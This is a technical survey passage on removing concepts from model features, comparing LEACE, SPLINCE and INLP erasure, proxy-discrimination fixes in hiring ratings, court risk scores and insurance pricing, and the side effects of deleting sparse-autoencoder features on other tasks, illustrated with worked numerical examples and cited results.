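If several features carry the concept, deleting one leaves the concept in the others. *Linear erasure* changes all the features so that no linear classifier can detect the concept in them. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that three conditions are equivalent: no linear classifier predicts the concept better than a constant guess, every feature has zero covariance with the concept, and the features have the same average whether the concept is present or absent. Their method, also called LEACE, meets these conditions while moving the features as little as possible in mean squared distance.

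For a single concept and activations that average zero, LEACE replaces the kept activations $\mathbf a$ with

$$\mathbf a' = \mathbf a - \frac{\boldsymbol\delta\cdot\mathbf a}{\boldsymbol\delta\cdot\boldsymbol\sigma}\,\boldsymbol\sigma,$$

where $\boldsymbol\sigma$ holds their covariances with the removed concept. The product $\boldsymbol\delta\cdot\mathbf a$ is the same prediction of water from the kept concepts that determined how refitting changes the weights. LEACE subtracts a multiple of this prediction from each activation, in proportion to that activation's covariance with water.

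On biased data, erasing water with LEACE also removes information about the bird. In the example, beak and sand have covariances of 0.8 and 1 with water, so the only combination that survives is beak − 0.8 × sand. The readout on the erased features becomes 0.18 × beak − 0.144 × sand. Refitting this readout doesn't change it, because under squared loss the original weights are already the best ones for LEACE-erased features. Its squared error is 0.935 in training and 0.746 on balanced data, worse than after zeroing water's weight or refitting without it. The score still depends on the background, but in the opposite direction, since sand now counts as evidence against a waterbird.

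This happens with any useful readout if the concept and the label are correlated. The covariance between the score and water has two parts. The first is positive, because waterbirds score higher and are more often on water. The second is the covariance among birds of the same kind, which must be negative for the total to be zero. Estimating $\boldsymbol\sigma$ and $\boldsymbol\delta$ on balanced data avoids the problem in this example. Beak and water are then uncorrelated, so LEACE deletes the sand score and leaves the beak unchanged, and refitting gives an error of 0.500.

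Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the language model BERT's representations of the biographies in *Bias in Bios*. They measured bias as the typical gap across professions between the shares of women and men whose profession the classifier identified correctly. Erasure reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the profession classifier on the erased features raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. The gap can rise again because the erasure guarantee covers average scores over all biographies, not the scores of men and women within one profession. The guarantee also does not cover nonlinear classifiers, which can sometimes detect a concept from, for example, a difference in variance.

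### SPLINCE and refitting after erasure

All projections of this kind that linearly erase a concept delete the same directions, but they project the features onto different subspaces. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, which uses a subspace that preserves each feature's covariance with the label. Among projections that erase the concept and preserve these covariances, SPLINCE changes the features least.

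In the beak-and-sand example, any such method leaves only beak − 0.8 × sand. LEACE replaces the beak score with 0.68 times this combination. SPLINCE uses 2.78 times the combination, which restores the beak score's original covariance of 1 with the target. This amplifies the remaining information but does not recover the bird information that was lost.

Refitting can undo this difference. Holstege and colleagues prove that if the refit has no penalty on the weights and a unique best solution, all projections that delete the same directions give identical predictions. In the example, the refitted readout gives the larger features smaller weights. The choice of projection matters if the designer does not refit, or refits with a penalty. A penalty on squared weights favors the SPLINCE features, because they need less than a quarter of the weight to produce the same score.

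To test this, Holstege and colleagues trained BERT to recognise professors in *Bias in Bios* and varied how strongly being a professor correlated with being male. They erased gender with SPLINCE, LEACE or the older method SAL, refitted the last layer with a squared penalty chosen on validation data, and tested it on balanced data. As the correlation grew, SPLINCE outperformed the other two in average and worst-group accuracy. When profession and gender matched 90% of the time, LEACE kept only 7% of the features' covariance with the label, and SAL kept 0.1%. With a very weak penalty of 0.0001, the difference in accuracy disappeared, as the theorem predicts. They also found no significant difference between the methods after refitting on all 28 professions.

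The projections had clearly different effects without refitting. In the language model Llama 2 7B, Holstege and colleagues measured how much the odds of "he" over "she" rise with a profession's stereotype and with its factual gender, as in "waitress". All three projections removed most of the stereotype's effect.

| | Odds ratio for stereotype | Odds ratio for factual gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.59 | 15.71 |
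| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

SPLINCE raised the effect of factual gender well above its original level, which is consistent with the amplification in the beak example. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLINCE can distort the features and that they have no theory of when keeping the covariance helps.

### When a probe learns the wrong direction

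Older removal methods first train a *probe*, a classifier that predicts the concept from the features. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe, deletes the direction of its weights from the features, and repeats until no linear probe can predict the concept. Kumar and colleagues prove that the probe may learn the wrong direction even if the concept's own features predict it perfectly. This happens under max-margin training if main-task features also help classify the examples closest to the probe's boundary.

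Suppose a bird feature is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. A water feature is +1 for waterbirds on water and −1 for landbirds on land, but it is stronger for the exceptions, at −2 for waterbirds on land and +2 for landbirds on water. The water feature alone can separate water from land, but the max-margin probe gives it a weight of 2/3 and the bird feature a weight of 1/3, because using both features allows a smaller weight norm.

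Deleting the probe's direction replaces the bird feature with 0.8 × bird − 0.4 × water. A classifier that previously used only the bird feature now depends on the background. With two features, a second round of INLP would delete the only remaining direction, leaving the classifier with no information about birds.

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on text classifiers that they had trained not to use the concept, so a good removal method should not have changed them. In one task, the classifier had to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "never". Whenever concept and label were correlated, INLP eventually reduced this classifier to random guessing. Two classifiers of tweets fell below 60% accuracy. Stopping INLP early can also leave a classifier relying more on the concept than it did at the start. On synthetic text where concept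 and label agreed 80% of the time, changing the concept shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points when accuracy began to fall, which was more than before INLP began.

A similar result has been proved for *adversarial removal*, which trains the representation so that a probe fails to detect the concept. A representation that still contains the concept can make the probe fail just as well as one without it, while performing better on the main task.

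Ravfogel, INLP's first author, replied in an online comment that "such constructions exist" but that the methods work in practice. In another comment, Ravfogel agreed that in classification, the directions free of a concept are not simply those at right angles to the probe's weights.

Belrose and colleagues accept the criticism of INLP and offer LEACE as a less destructive alternative. To remove parts of speech from one layer of BERT, INLP deleted 360 dimensions over 20 rounds and still left some of the information, whereas LEACE deleted 17 and left none that a linear classifier could use. LEACE does not train a probe, so the proof about max-margin probes does not apply to it. But it relies on covariance with the concept, and in biased data the bird's own features also covary with the concept, as the beak-and-sand example shows.

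### What a probe for leftover information shows

The kept concepts contain information about water if a probe can predict water from them, but the readout may not use that information. In the sand example, beak and sand together predict 60% of the variance in water. This figure is the same for the zeroed and refitted classifiers because they keep the same concepts, even though the zeroed readout ignores sand and the refitted one gives it a weight of 0.238.

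Probing the classifier's score instead of its features is informative only on balanced data. On biased data, the score explains 32% of the variance in water background after zeroing the weight and 53% after retraining, but part of each figure arises only because waterbirds are usually on water. On balanced data, the figures are 0% and 13%, and the 13% reflects a dependence on the background. Because bird and background are correlated in biased data, a probe of the features should still beat chance there after a successful removal. If 95% of birds have the matching background, features that identify the bird perfectly also predict the background correctly 95% of the time.

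A probe's failure to detect the concept does not prove that the removal worked either. After LEACE, a linear probe cannot detect the concept, but in the example sand still lowers the readout's waterbird score.

*Amnesic probing* tries to measure directly whether a model uses a concept, by erasing the concept and checking whether performance drops. Kumar and colleagues object that performance also drops when the erasure damages other features, as it did in their clean classifiers. The choice of erasure method can also change the conclusion. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from BERT one layer at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

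A more direct test is to change the background behind the same bird and see whether the prediction changes. If that is impossible, Kumar and colleagues suggest comparing the classifier with a clean one on the groups where the correlation breaks, such as ducks in woods. Their *spuriousness score* is

$$\psi = \left|1-\frac{\text{accuracy of the classifier on those groups}}{\text{accuracy of a clean classifier on those groups}}\right|.$$

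The clean classifier is trained only on examples with one value of the concept, such as pictures with water. If the clean classifier gets 80% of the exceptions right and the edited classifier gets 60%, the score is 0.25. On synthetic text, where the concept could also be changed directly, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with the direct test. The score depends on the clean classifier's accuracy, though. Waterbirds has few landbirds on water to train on, so the clean classifier may do poorly on the exceptions, which would make the edited classifier look better than it is.

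## Removing an attribute when the training labels are biased

In the examples so far, the labels were correct. Even the rare training pictures of ducks in woods were labelled "waterbird". Suppose instead that annotators relied on the background and labelled some of those ducks as landbirds. A readout that fits these labels well repeats the annotators' mistakes. The same happens when the labels are past human decisions, such as ratings of job applicants by managers who favoured men. In such cases the designer doesn't want the closest fit to the labels, and a readout trained without the unwanted attribute can be worse than one trained with it and edited afterwards.

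### An example with biased ratings

Suppose the first concept is an applicant's experience, scaled to a variance of 1, and the second is sex, coded +1 for men and −1 for women, with equal numbers of each. Their correlation is 0.8. The managers' ratings equal 0.5 × experience + 0.4 × sex, but the designer wants 0.5 × experience alone.

A readout trained on both concepts reproduces the ratings exactly. Zeroing its weight on sex leaves 0.5 × experience, which is the intended target. Refitting without sex moves part of the removed weight onto experience, raising its weight from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.82.

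| | Experience weight | Sex weight | Squared error on the ratings | Squared error on the intended target | Average gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.60 |
| Zeroed | 0.50 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Refitted | 0.82 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 1.31 |

The refitted readout doesn't take sex as an input, but part of the weight it gives to experience is there because experience is a sign that the applicant is a man. Of the 0.80 that the managers' bias added to the gap, 0.51 remains. Refitting would still look better in a test on further ratings by the same managers, since it has the lower error on them.

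### The same data with correct labels

In the beak and water example, the same algebra showed that refitting was better because the beak score was noisy. Here the weight on sex reflects only the managers' bonus, so none of it should be shifted to experience.

The training data may not show whether the labels are biased. If random noise with a variance of 0.09 is added to the managers' biased ratings, the variances and covariances match those of a different situation, in which the ratings are correct and experience equals the rating plus noise of variance 0.18 that is unrelated to sex. Least squares uses only variances and covariances, so it gives the same weights in both situations. If the ratings are correct, the best weight for experience is 0.82, and zeroing the weight for sex gives a squared error 0.10 higher than refitting without it. If the ratings contain a bonus for men, the best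 weight for experience is 0.5, and refitting gives the higher error, again by 0.10. The designer has to find out how the labels were produced or collect some trustworthy ones.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes an audit that compares how heavily a model uses a feature when trained with and without the attribute. Experience would fail this audit because its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.82 when sex is left out of the model. But it would fail by the same amount if the ratings were correct. The paper also notes that the test can identify either of two features as a proxy for the other, depending on where the auditor starts.

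### Training with the attribute and then averaging it out

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a method for cases where the law forbids using race, sex or age but other variables correlate with them. The paper illustrates the method with data from a US system that predicts which unemployed workers will use up their benefits and sends them to job-search services. According to Pope and Sydnor, the method eliminates proxy effects and keeps accuracy that dropping contentious variables such as zip codes would lose.

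Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, apply the method to risk scores in criminal justice. They train a linear model on all the inputs, including race, and then give everyone the same average value for race when making predictions, which is equivalent to zeroing the weight on race and correcting the intercept. None of the eight widely used tools they surveyed had race as an input, so those tools correspond to refitting without race.

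In a made-up example, a model predicts which defendants will miss a court date. Fifty defendants are Black and 50 are white, and 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants have a criminal record.

| | Weight on a criminal record | Average predicted risk, white | Average predicted risk, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race used | 0.541 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Race left out of training | 0.707 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
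| Race averaged out after training | 0.541 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

Leaving race out raises the weight on a record by 0.166, which is the weight on race (0.330) times the coefficient from regressing race on the record (about 0.50). Averaging race out still leaves a 27-point gap, because a larger share of the Black defendants have records. Yang and Dobbie do not consider that gap unwarranted.

They then used 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which judges had released a Black or white man before trial. All 11 inputs, including age, past convictions and the type of charge, correlated with race, so a model restricted to inputs uncorrelated with race would have had none. The table shows what would happen if the city released the half of these defendants with the lowest scores.

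| | Black share of those released | Share of those released who miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Race used | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race left out of training | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Race averaged out after training | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Trained on white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Yang and Dobbie estimate that averaging race out instead of leaving it out would have released 3,500 more Black defendants citywide over the period, with 76 more missed court dates. Still, most of the change in the table comes from no longer using race at all, rather than from the method of removing it. Race had a weight of only 3.5 percentage points in these data, so refitting without it shifted little weight to other inputs. The largest change was in the weight for a drunk-driving charge, which went from −6.4 to −7.2 points. If the city released 90% of defendants, the Black share would differ by 0.05 points between the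 two methods.

### Three insurance prices

Insurance claims are real costs, so labels based on them may be accurate. But EU rules forbid insurers to price by sex, directly or indirectly (Lindholm et al., *Insurance Pricing*, 2023), so insurers still may not use some of the information in those labels.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*, define direct and indirect discrimination mathematically and give a formula for a price that avoids both. Write $\mu(x,d)$ for the expected claims of a customer with permitted characteristics $x$ and protected attribute $d$. The three prices are

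$$\underbrace{\mu(x,d)}_{\text{best estimate}},\qquad \underbrace{\sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d\mid x)}_{\text{unawareness}},\qquad \underbrace{\sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P^*(d)}_{\text{discrimination-free}}.$$

A model trained without the attribute learns the unawareness price. This price averages over the attribute with weights $P(d\mid x)$ that depend on the customer, so the car in effect serves as a proxy for the customer's sex. The discrimination-free price also averages over the attribute, but it uses the same weights $P^*(d)$ for everyone.

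Suppose that a woman with a family car costs 200, and that the cost rises by 200 for a man and by 100 for a sports car. The two types of car are equally common, and men drive 80% of the sports cars and 20% of the family cars.

| | Sports car | Family car |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, men | 500 | 400 |
| Best estimate, women | 300 | 200 |
| Unawareness price | 460 | 240 |
| Discrimination-free price | 400 | 300 |

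The unawareness price is 220 higher for a sports car, although the car itself adds only 100. Both prices bring in 350 per customer on average, which covers the claims.

In a linear model, the discrimination-free price again amounts to zeroing the attribute's weight and correcting the intercept, but the formula works for any model. When the model isn't linear, the prices may not add up to the total cost of claims. If men with sports cars cost 600 instead of 500, the average claim is 390, but the discrimination-free prices of 450 and 300 average only 375. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) calls the attribute's shares in the whole population the most natural choice for $P^*$, but allows other choices that make the totals match. In this example, a weight of 0.56 on men would make them match. The paper also notes that the causal justification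 for the formula holds only if claims follow a certain causal structure.

Later work mostly extends this approach. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) uses a different method to handle several protected attributes at once. It describes *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* (2026), by Lindholm and colleagues, as a way to measure proxy discrimination. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) deals with attributes available only in privacy-protected form.

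### When zeroing does not recover the intended rule

Zeroing gave exactly the right answer in the ratings example because three conditions held, each of which can fail: the data recorded sex correctly, the managers' bonus was the same for every man, and the weight on experience was right once the model included sex.

Even a small share of errors in the recorded attribute can remove much of the benefit of including it in training. If 5% of the applicants, chosen at random, have the wrong sex on file, including sex in training gives experience a weight of 0.63 instead of 0.50. With 10% wrong, the weight is 0.70, and more than half of the advantage over refitting without sex is lost. Some organisations have no record of the attribute and estimate it from other data. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives a counterexample in which predictions are independent of the estimated attribute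 but not of the true one.

The bias may also change the weight on another attribute instead of adding a fixed bonus. If managers gave experience a weight of 0.5 for men and 0.3 for women, averaging over sex would give about 0.4, while a designer who thinks the men's ratings were fair wants 0.5. Yang and Dobbie's example has this problem. Their figures imply that a criminal record raises the risk of missing court by 67 points for white defendants and by 38 for Black defendants, so the weight of 54 points is wrong for both groups.

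Their second method avoids the averaging by training only on white defendants and applying those weights to everyone. They suggest it when records and outcomes are more reliable for white defendants, for instance because of biased policing. In the New York data, a property charge lowers the predicted risk by 1.3 points in the full model but raises it by 2.6 points in the white-only model. The choice of reference group can therefore reverse a weight's sign, even though similar shares of Black defendants are released under the two methods.

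The weight on the attribute can reflect both bias and real information. Suppose that half of the 0.4 weight on sex comes from the managers' bonus and the other half from skills that experience does not measure. The best weight on experience alone is then 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.66. Zeroing the weight on sex leaves the weight on experience 0.16 too low, while refitting without sex makes it 0.16 too high.

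If an input is biased, removing the attribute by either method can do harm. Suppose police record more offences for Black people than for white people who behave the same way. A model trained on accurate outcomes would give being Black a negative weight to offset the inflated records, and zeroing that weight would remove the correction. Yang and Dobbie know of no systematic remedy for mismeasured inputs, and they say their methods do not directly correct mismeasured outcomes either. They also acknowledge that their data cover only defendants whom judges released, which can distort all the weights.

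### Objections to using the attribute in training

US courts subject government decisions that classify people by race to strict scrutiny, their most demanding test. In the *Iowa Law Review*, Prince and Schwarcz list models that isolate the predictive power of permitted variables as a possible remedy for proxy discrimination. But they also say, in a passage Yang and Dobbie quote, that the process itself explicitly discriminates in order to prevent discrimination. Yang and Dobbie answer that the law forbids treating people differently because of race, and that under their method two people who differ only in race get the same score. They add that courts have accepted questions about race in the census and racial descriptions of suspects. These examples are analogies, and in 2020 Yang and Dobbie knew of no tool in use that worked as they proposed.

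A more accurate alternative is to use race in the predictions and then set a different cutoff for each group. Yang and Dobbie favor this approach on statistical grounds but doubt that it is legal. They cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because no Black candidates would have been immediately eligible for promotion. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues argue that regulators should require private companies to disclose their algorithms but should not restrict how the companies train them.

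Sometimes the law keeps the attribute out of the data. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask applicants their race, so they cannot train with it. Matthew, Miller and Tucker (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Historical Injustice*, conclude that such limits on data collection will fail because proxies exist. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) observes that policymakers may expect developers to find and delete strong proxies instead. In the ratings example, that would mean deleting experience, the one concept the designer wants to use.

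*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) proposes a milder test, under which an employer should drop a variable correlated with sex if the model is just as accurate without it. But when accuracy is measured against biased ratings, a variable can seem necessary because it helps to predict the bias.

The weight on race may also be too unstable to neutralise. In work that Yang and Dobbie discuss, the legal scholar Talia Gillis trained lasso models on different random samples of the same data, and only some of the models used race. Yang and Dobbie suggest subtracting from each input the part that race predicts, then training on what is left. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) also adjusts the inputs, after identifying which are strong proxies.

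Taken literally, Yang and Dobbie's suggestion goes wrong in the ratings example. Training gives the adjusted input, experience − 0.8 × sex, the correct weight of 0.5, but the resulting score is 0.5 × experience − 0.4 × sex, which favours women by as much as the managers favoured men. The score has a squared error of 0.16 on the intended target, worse than refitting's 0.10, and computing it requires knowing each applicant's sex. Applying the weight of 0.5 to unadjusted experience fixes these problems in a linear model. A more complex model has no single weight to reuse, but averaging its predictions over the attribute, as in the insurance formula, still works.

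## Effects on other tasks that use the same features

One set of concept activations often serves several tasks. The network that measures beaks and water for the bird classifier might also feed a second readout that sorts photographs by scene, and that readout should use water. The weights of all the readouts form a table with one row per task and one column per concept. Task $t$ gets the score

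$$s_t(x) = \sum_j W_{tj}\,a_j(x) + b_t.$$

A task with more than two classes takes up several rows, one for each class. Four edits to this system affect the other tasks differently:

- **Zeroing one entry**, such as water's weight for birds, changes only that task's scores. Every other task's scores stay exactly the same on every input.
- **Refitting one row** also leaves every other task's scores exactly the same, however far the weights in that row move, because the activations are frozen.
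- **Zeroing a whole column** subtracts $W_{uk}\,a_k(x)$ from the score of every task $u$. Only tasks that gave the concept no weight are sure to keep their scores.
- **Fully retraining the extractor** changes the activations themselves, so no task is sure to keep its scores, even if it never used water.

### Water in two tasks

In the earlier example, the bird readout has a weight of 0.265 on the beak and 0.588 on water. Add a scene task that separates shore from inland, with a target of variance 1. Water has a correlation of 0.9 with this target and trees have −0.6. If their errors are independent, water and trees have a correlation of −0.54. Suppose each readout uses only two concepts:

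| | Beak | Water | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.265 | 0.588 | 0 |
| Scene | 0 | 0.813 | −0.161 |

The next table gives the results on balanced data, where bird and background are independent. The percentages assume normal distributions and a threshold at zero.

| | Bird, squared error | Bird, correct | Scene, squared error | Scene, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.957 | 62% | 0.172 | 86% |
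| Water zeroed for birds only | 0.611 | 75% | 0.172 | 86% |
| Bird row refitted without water | 0.500 | 75% | 0.172 | 86% |
| Water column zeroed | 0.611 | 75% | 0.833 | 70% |
| Water column deleted, both rows refitted | 0.500 | 75% | 0.640 | 70% |

Deleting the column helps the bird task no more than zeroing a single entry, and it lowers accuracy on the scene task by 16 percentage points. Refitting the scene row afterwards reduces its squared error but doesn't improve its accuracy, because trees are the only concept left.

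The effect of full retraining depends on how much it weakens the water activation. If retraining for the bird task halves the activation, the old scene readout's error rises from 0.172 to 0.337. Refitting the scene row would reverse this increase by doubling water's weight. If the new extractor no longer measures water, refitting on trees cannot bring the error below 0.640.

### The targeted probe perturbation test

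With unnamed features, a designer cannot easily tell which other tasks a deletion will harm. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, introduced a test that measures this harm, called *targeted probe perturbation*. They start with texts that each belong to one of several classes, such as biographies from different professions. For each class they train a linear probe on a language model's internal activity to distinguish that class from the others. They then rank the sparse autoencoder's features for class $c$ by

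$$I(a,c) = (\mathbf d_a\cdot\mathbf P_c)\,(\bar a_{\text{in}}-\bar a_{\text{out}}),$$

where $\mathbf d_a$ is the direction of feature $a$ and $\mathbf P_c$ holds the probe's weights. Their product is the feature's weight in row $c$ of the table. The second factor is the difference between the feature's average activation on texts in the class and on other texts.

Next they set the top $N$ features for class $i$ to zero and measure the accuracy $A_{i,j}$ of the probe for every class $j$, without retraining any probe. If $A_j$ is that probe's accuracy before the deletion, the score is

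$$S = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,(A_i-A_{i,i})\;-\;\operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j-A_{i,j}).$$

This is the average loss for the targeted class minus the average loss for the others. For example, if deleting the accountant features lowers the accountant probe from 95% to 75% and the other probes by 4 points on average, those features contribute 0.16. (The 2024 paper prints maxima where this formula has means, and the printed signs are the other way round.)

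*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes the test in a suite of eight evaluations. It uses five professions and five categories of Amazon products, and deletes between 5 and 500 features. After each deletion, it adds back the autoencoder's reconstruction error so that only the chosen features change. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) follows the same procedure.

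The test deletes whole columns, which removes those features from every probe. Zeroing the same features in only one probe's row would leave the other probes unchanged, and the score would be the targeted probe's loss.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the test five times on each of four widely used autoencoders. The table gives the average scores.

| Language model | Features in the autoencoder | 20 deleted | 100 deleted | 500 deleted |
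|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,000 | 0.069 | 0.220 | 0.400 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65,000 | 0.045 | 0.157 | 0.345 |
| GPT-2 small | 32,000 | 0.039 | 0.147 | 0.337 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,000 | 0.026 | 0.062 | 0.127 |

Deleting 20 features, about as many as a person can inspect, harms the targeted class by only 3 to 7 points more than the others. These low scores could mean that the deletion barely affects any probe, or that it harms all of them about equally. The score of 0.400, a 40-point difference, is easier to interpret. If the probes start near 95% accuracy and cannot fall much below the 50% expected from guessing, the targeted probe can lose about 45 points, so the others must have lost about 5 or fewer on average. Large deletions can therefore be fairly selective, at least in the smaller Gemma autoencoder.

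*SAEBench* also found that, among the autoencoders published for Gemma, the wider ones scored lower. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that wider autoencoders split one concept into many narrow features. If so, a designer would have to delete more columns to remove the same concept, and each deleted column could matter to another task.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) points out that because the score is a difference, a method can raise it just by making larger edits. *ClasSAE* (2026) adds that one autoencoder can score higher than another when few features are deleted but lower when many are. It therefore also tests a graded edit, which reduces a feature most when it fires strongly and is informative about the class. Features that fire weakly stay almost unchanged, which should limit the harm to other classes.

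Chanin recommends against using the test to compare autoencoders. With 50 features deleted, the larger Gemma autoencoder scored 0.094 on average, but scores from two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. For every autoencoder he trained, scores with at least 50 features deleted fell as training went on. On artificial data with known true features, the score with 10 features deleted had a correlation of −0.03 with how well an autoencoder had recovered the true features. The test did identify badly broken autoencoders, which scored close to zero.

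These faults matter less to a designer who has one autoencoder and wants to know what a deletion will harm. The individual probes' accuracies show this directly, so the designer should look at them separately instead of relying on their difference.

### Concepts that are spurious for only some classes

The same conflict can arise between classes of a single task. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports 322 spurious features, across 233 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, that are each enough on their own to make a classifier predict a class. The classifier labelled bird feeders without birds as "hummingbird" and graffiti as "freight car". Jets of water appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifier labelled many fountains as fireboats. A jet of water is still good evidence for a fountain, so deleting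 the feature for every class would make fountains harder to recognise.

In Enouen and Galhotra's method, the expert decides once for each concept whether to keep or remove it, and they acknowledge that the method does not directly handle concepts that are spurious for only some classes. Their reweighting is also meant to make the removed concept independent of every label, which would weaken its link with "fountain" as well as with "fireboat".

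The per-class pruning that Yuksekgonul and colleagues use avoids this by zeroing one entry. Neuhaus and colleagues' method, SpuFix, does something similar for networks without named concepts. For each class they multiply the last layer's activations by the class's weights and find the main directions in which the results vary across that class's training pictures. The class's score is then a constant plus a contribution $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ from each direction $l$. A person marks the set $\mathcal S_k$ of spurious directions for class $k$, and the new score is

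$$s_k'(x) = s_k(x)-\sum_{l\in\mathcal S_k}\max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\,0\}.$$

SpuFix measures contributions relative to the class's average, so it removes only the score added by an above-average amount of bird feeder. Zeroing a weight would remove the whole contribution, including any negative part. The scores of the other classes stay the same, but their probabilities change.

To test SpuFix, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 pictures for each of 100 spurious features, all showing the feature without the class. They measured how well the predicted probability of the class separates these from pictures that do show the class, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

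| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Separation before | Separation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, robust version | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |

The features were found in the first network and then transferred to the other two, which may partly explain the smaller gains in those two. Some of the first network's lost accuracy came from pictures in which the object was outside the frame, so the classifier had been right only because of the spurious feature.

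Class-specific editing takes more human work because someone has to judge each class-feature pair. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and a second person checked the features the first had marked.

Some researchers consider side effects when choosing which weight to edit. When Oikarinen and colleagues correct a confusion between two classes, they look for a concept that matters for the right class but not the wrong one, and that will have little effect on other classes. To change a prediction from "cricket" to "grasshopper", they used the concept "a green color". Hakemi and colleagues choose their single weight in a similar way, and expect a suitable one to be harder to find for a spurious feature than for a whole class.

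### Costs as the number of tasks grows

| Edit | Labels needed | Tasks to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Zero one entry | None | The edited task |
| Refit one row | The edited task's | The edited task |
| Zero a column | None | Every task that gave the concept weight |
| Retrain the extractor | The edited task's, plus every other task's to refit its row | All of them |

Zeroing a whole column takes one decision regardless of the number of tasks, while zeroing individual entries takes one decision for each affected task. After zeroing a column, however, the designer has to check the tasks that already worked. Under squared loss, the designer can start with the tasks that had the largest weights in that column, positive or negative, because their training error rises most.

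Refitting every row after such a deletion can take little computation under squared loss. The label-free correction described earlier adds $W_{uk}\boldsymbol\delta$ to the kept weights of task $u$. If all the tasks use the same concepts and the same training pictures, they share one $\boldsymbol\delta$, so a single regression corrects every row. With logistic loss, the designer generally has to refit each row on its own labels.

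Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, measured computing times on one task with 200 bird species. Their classifier compares parts of a picture with stored image patches, called prototypes, that act as its concepts. They added coloured squares to the training pictures of 100 species and asked 31 volunteers to remove the prototypes that represented the squares. Each volunteer removed 81 prototypes on average.

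| | Minutes of computing | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0.0 | −6.4 |
| Zeroing, then retraining the last layer | 8.4 | −0.6 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Retraining the network | 93.7 | +0.8 |

Retraining the network gave very uneven results, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points. Retraining the last layer penalised the weights of removed prototypes rather than excluding them, and in other experiments some of those weights grew back.

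Proto-RSet, a method by Donnelly and colleagues, approximates the loss near the best readout by a quadratic, as Optimal Brain Surgeon does. It then looks for readouts in which the removed weights are zero and the loss stays below a limit, and it warns the user if there are none. In a classifier of skin lesions, removing weights despite such a warning lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 57.9%.

If twenty tasks the size of the bird task shared a network, retraining it and then refitting every readout would take about 94 + 20 × 8.4 = 262 minutes, and the designer would have to test all twenty tasks again. Refitting one row would take 8.4 minutes, and zeroing one entry would take almost no time. Both would leave the other nineteen tasks' test results valid.

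The bird experiment cannot show side effects on other tasks because Proto-RSet gives each prototype a weight only for its own species, which makes zeroing an entry the same edit as zeroing a column. A limited search found no study that directly compares zeroing with refitting across many tasks, though one may exist. The most useful comparison would be after deleting a column, because zeroing an entry and refitting a row both leave the other tasks unchanged.

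## Results for image classifiers built on named concepts

In their work on Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models, Yuksekgonul and colleagues made the early case for zeroing, which helped a little in their study. Enouen and Galhotra later compared zeroing directly with retraining and found that zeroing helped one kind of classifier but badly damaged another.

### Zeroing under ten distribution shifts

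Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained five-class classifiers on MetaShift photographs, using 170 visual concepts. In one class, every training picture also showed something irrelevant, such as a dog with the bed. The test pictures of that class showed something else, such as a cat. The researchers set the weight of "dog" for the class "bed" to zero. In a second version, they also rescaled the class's other weights to restore their original total. The table gives accuracy in per cent, apparently on the shifted class alone.

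| Training → test | Unedited | Zeroed | Zeroed and rescaled | Fine-tuned on test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed: dog → cat | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 92.0 |
| Bed: cat → dog | 68.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 94.0 |
| Table: dog → cat | 52.0 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 76.0 |
| Table: cat → dog | 66.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 |
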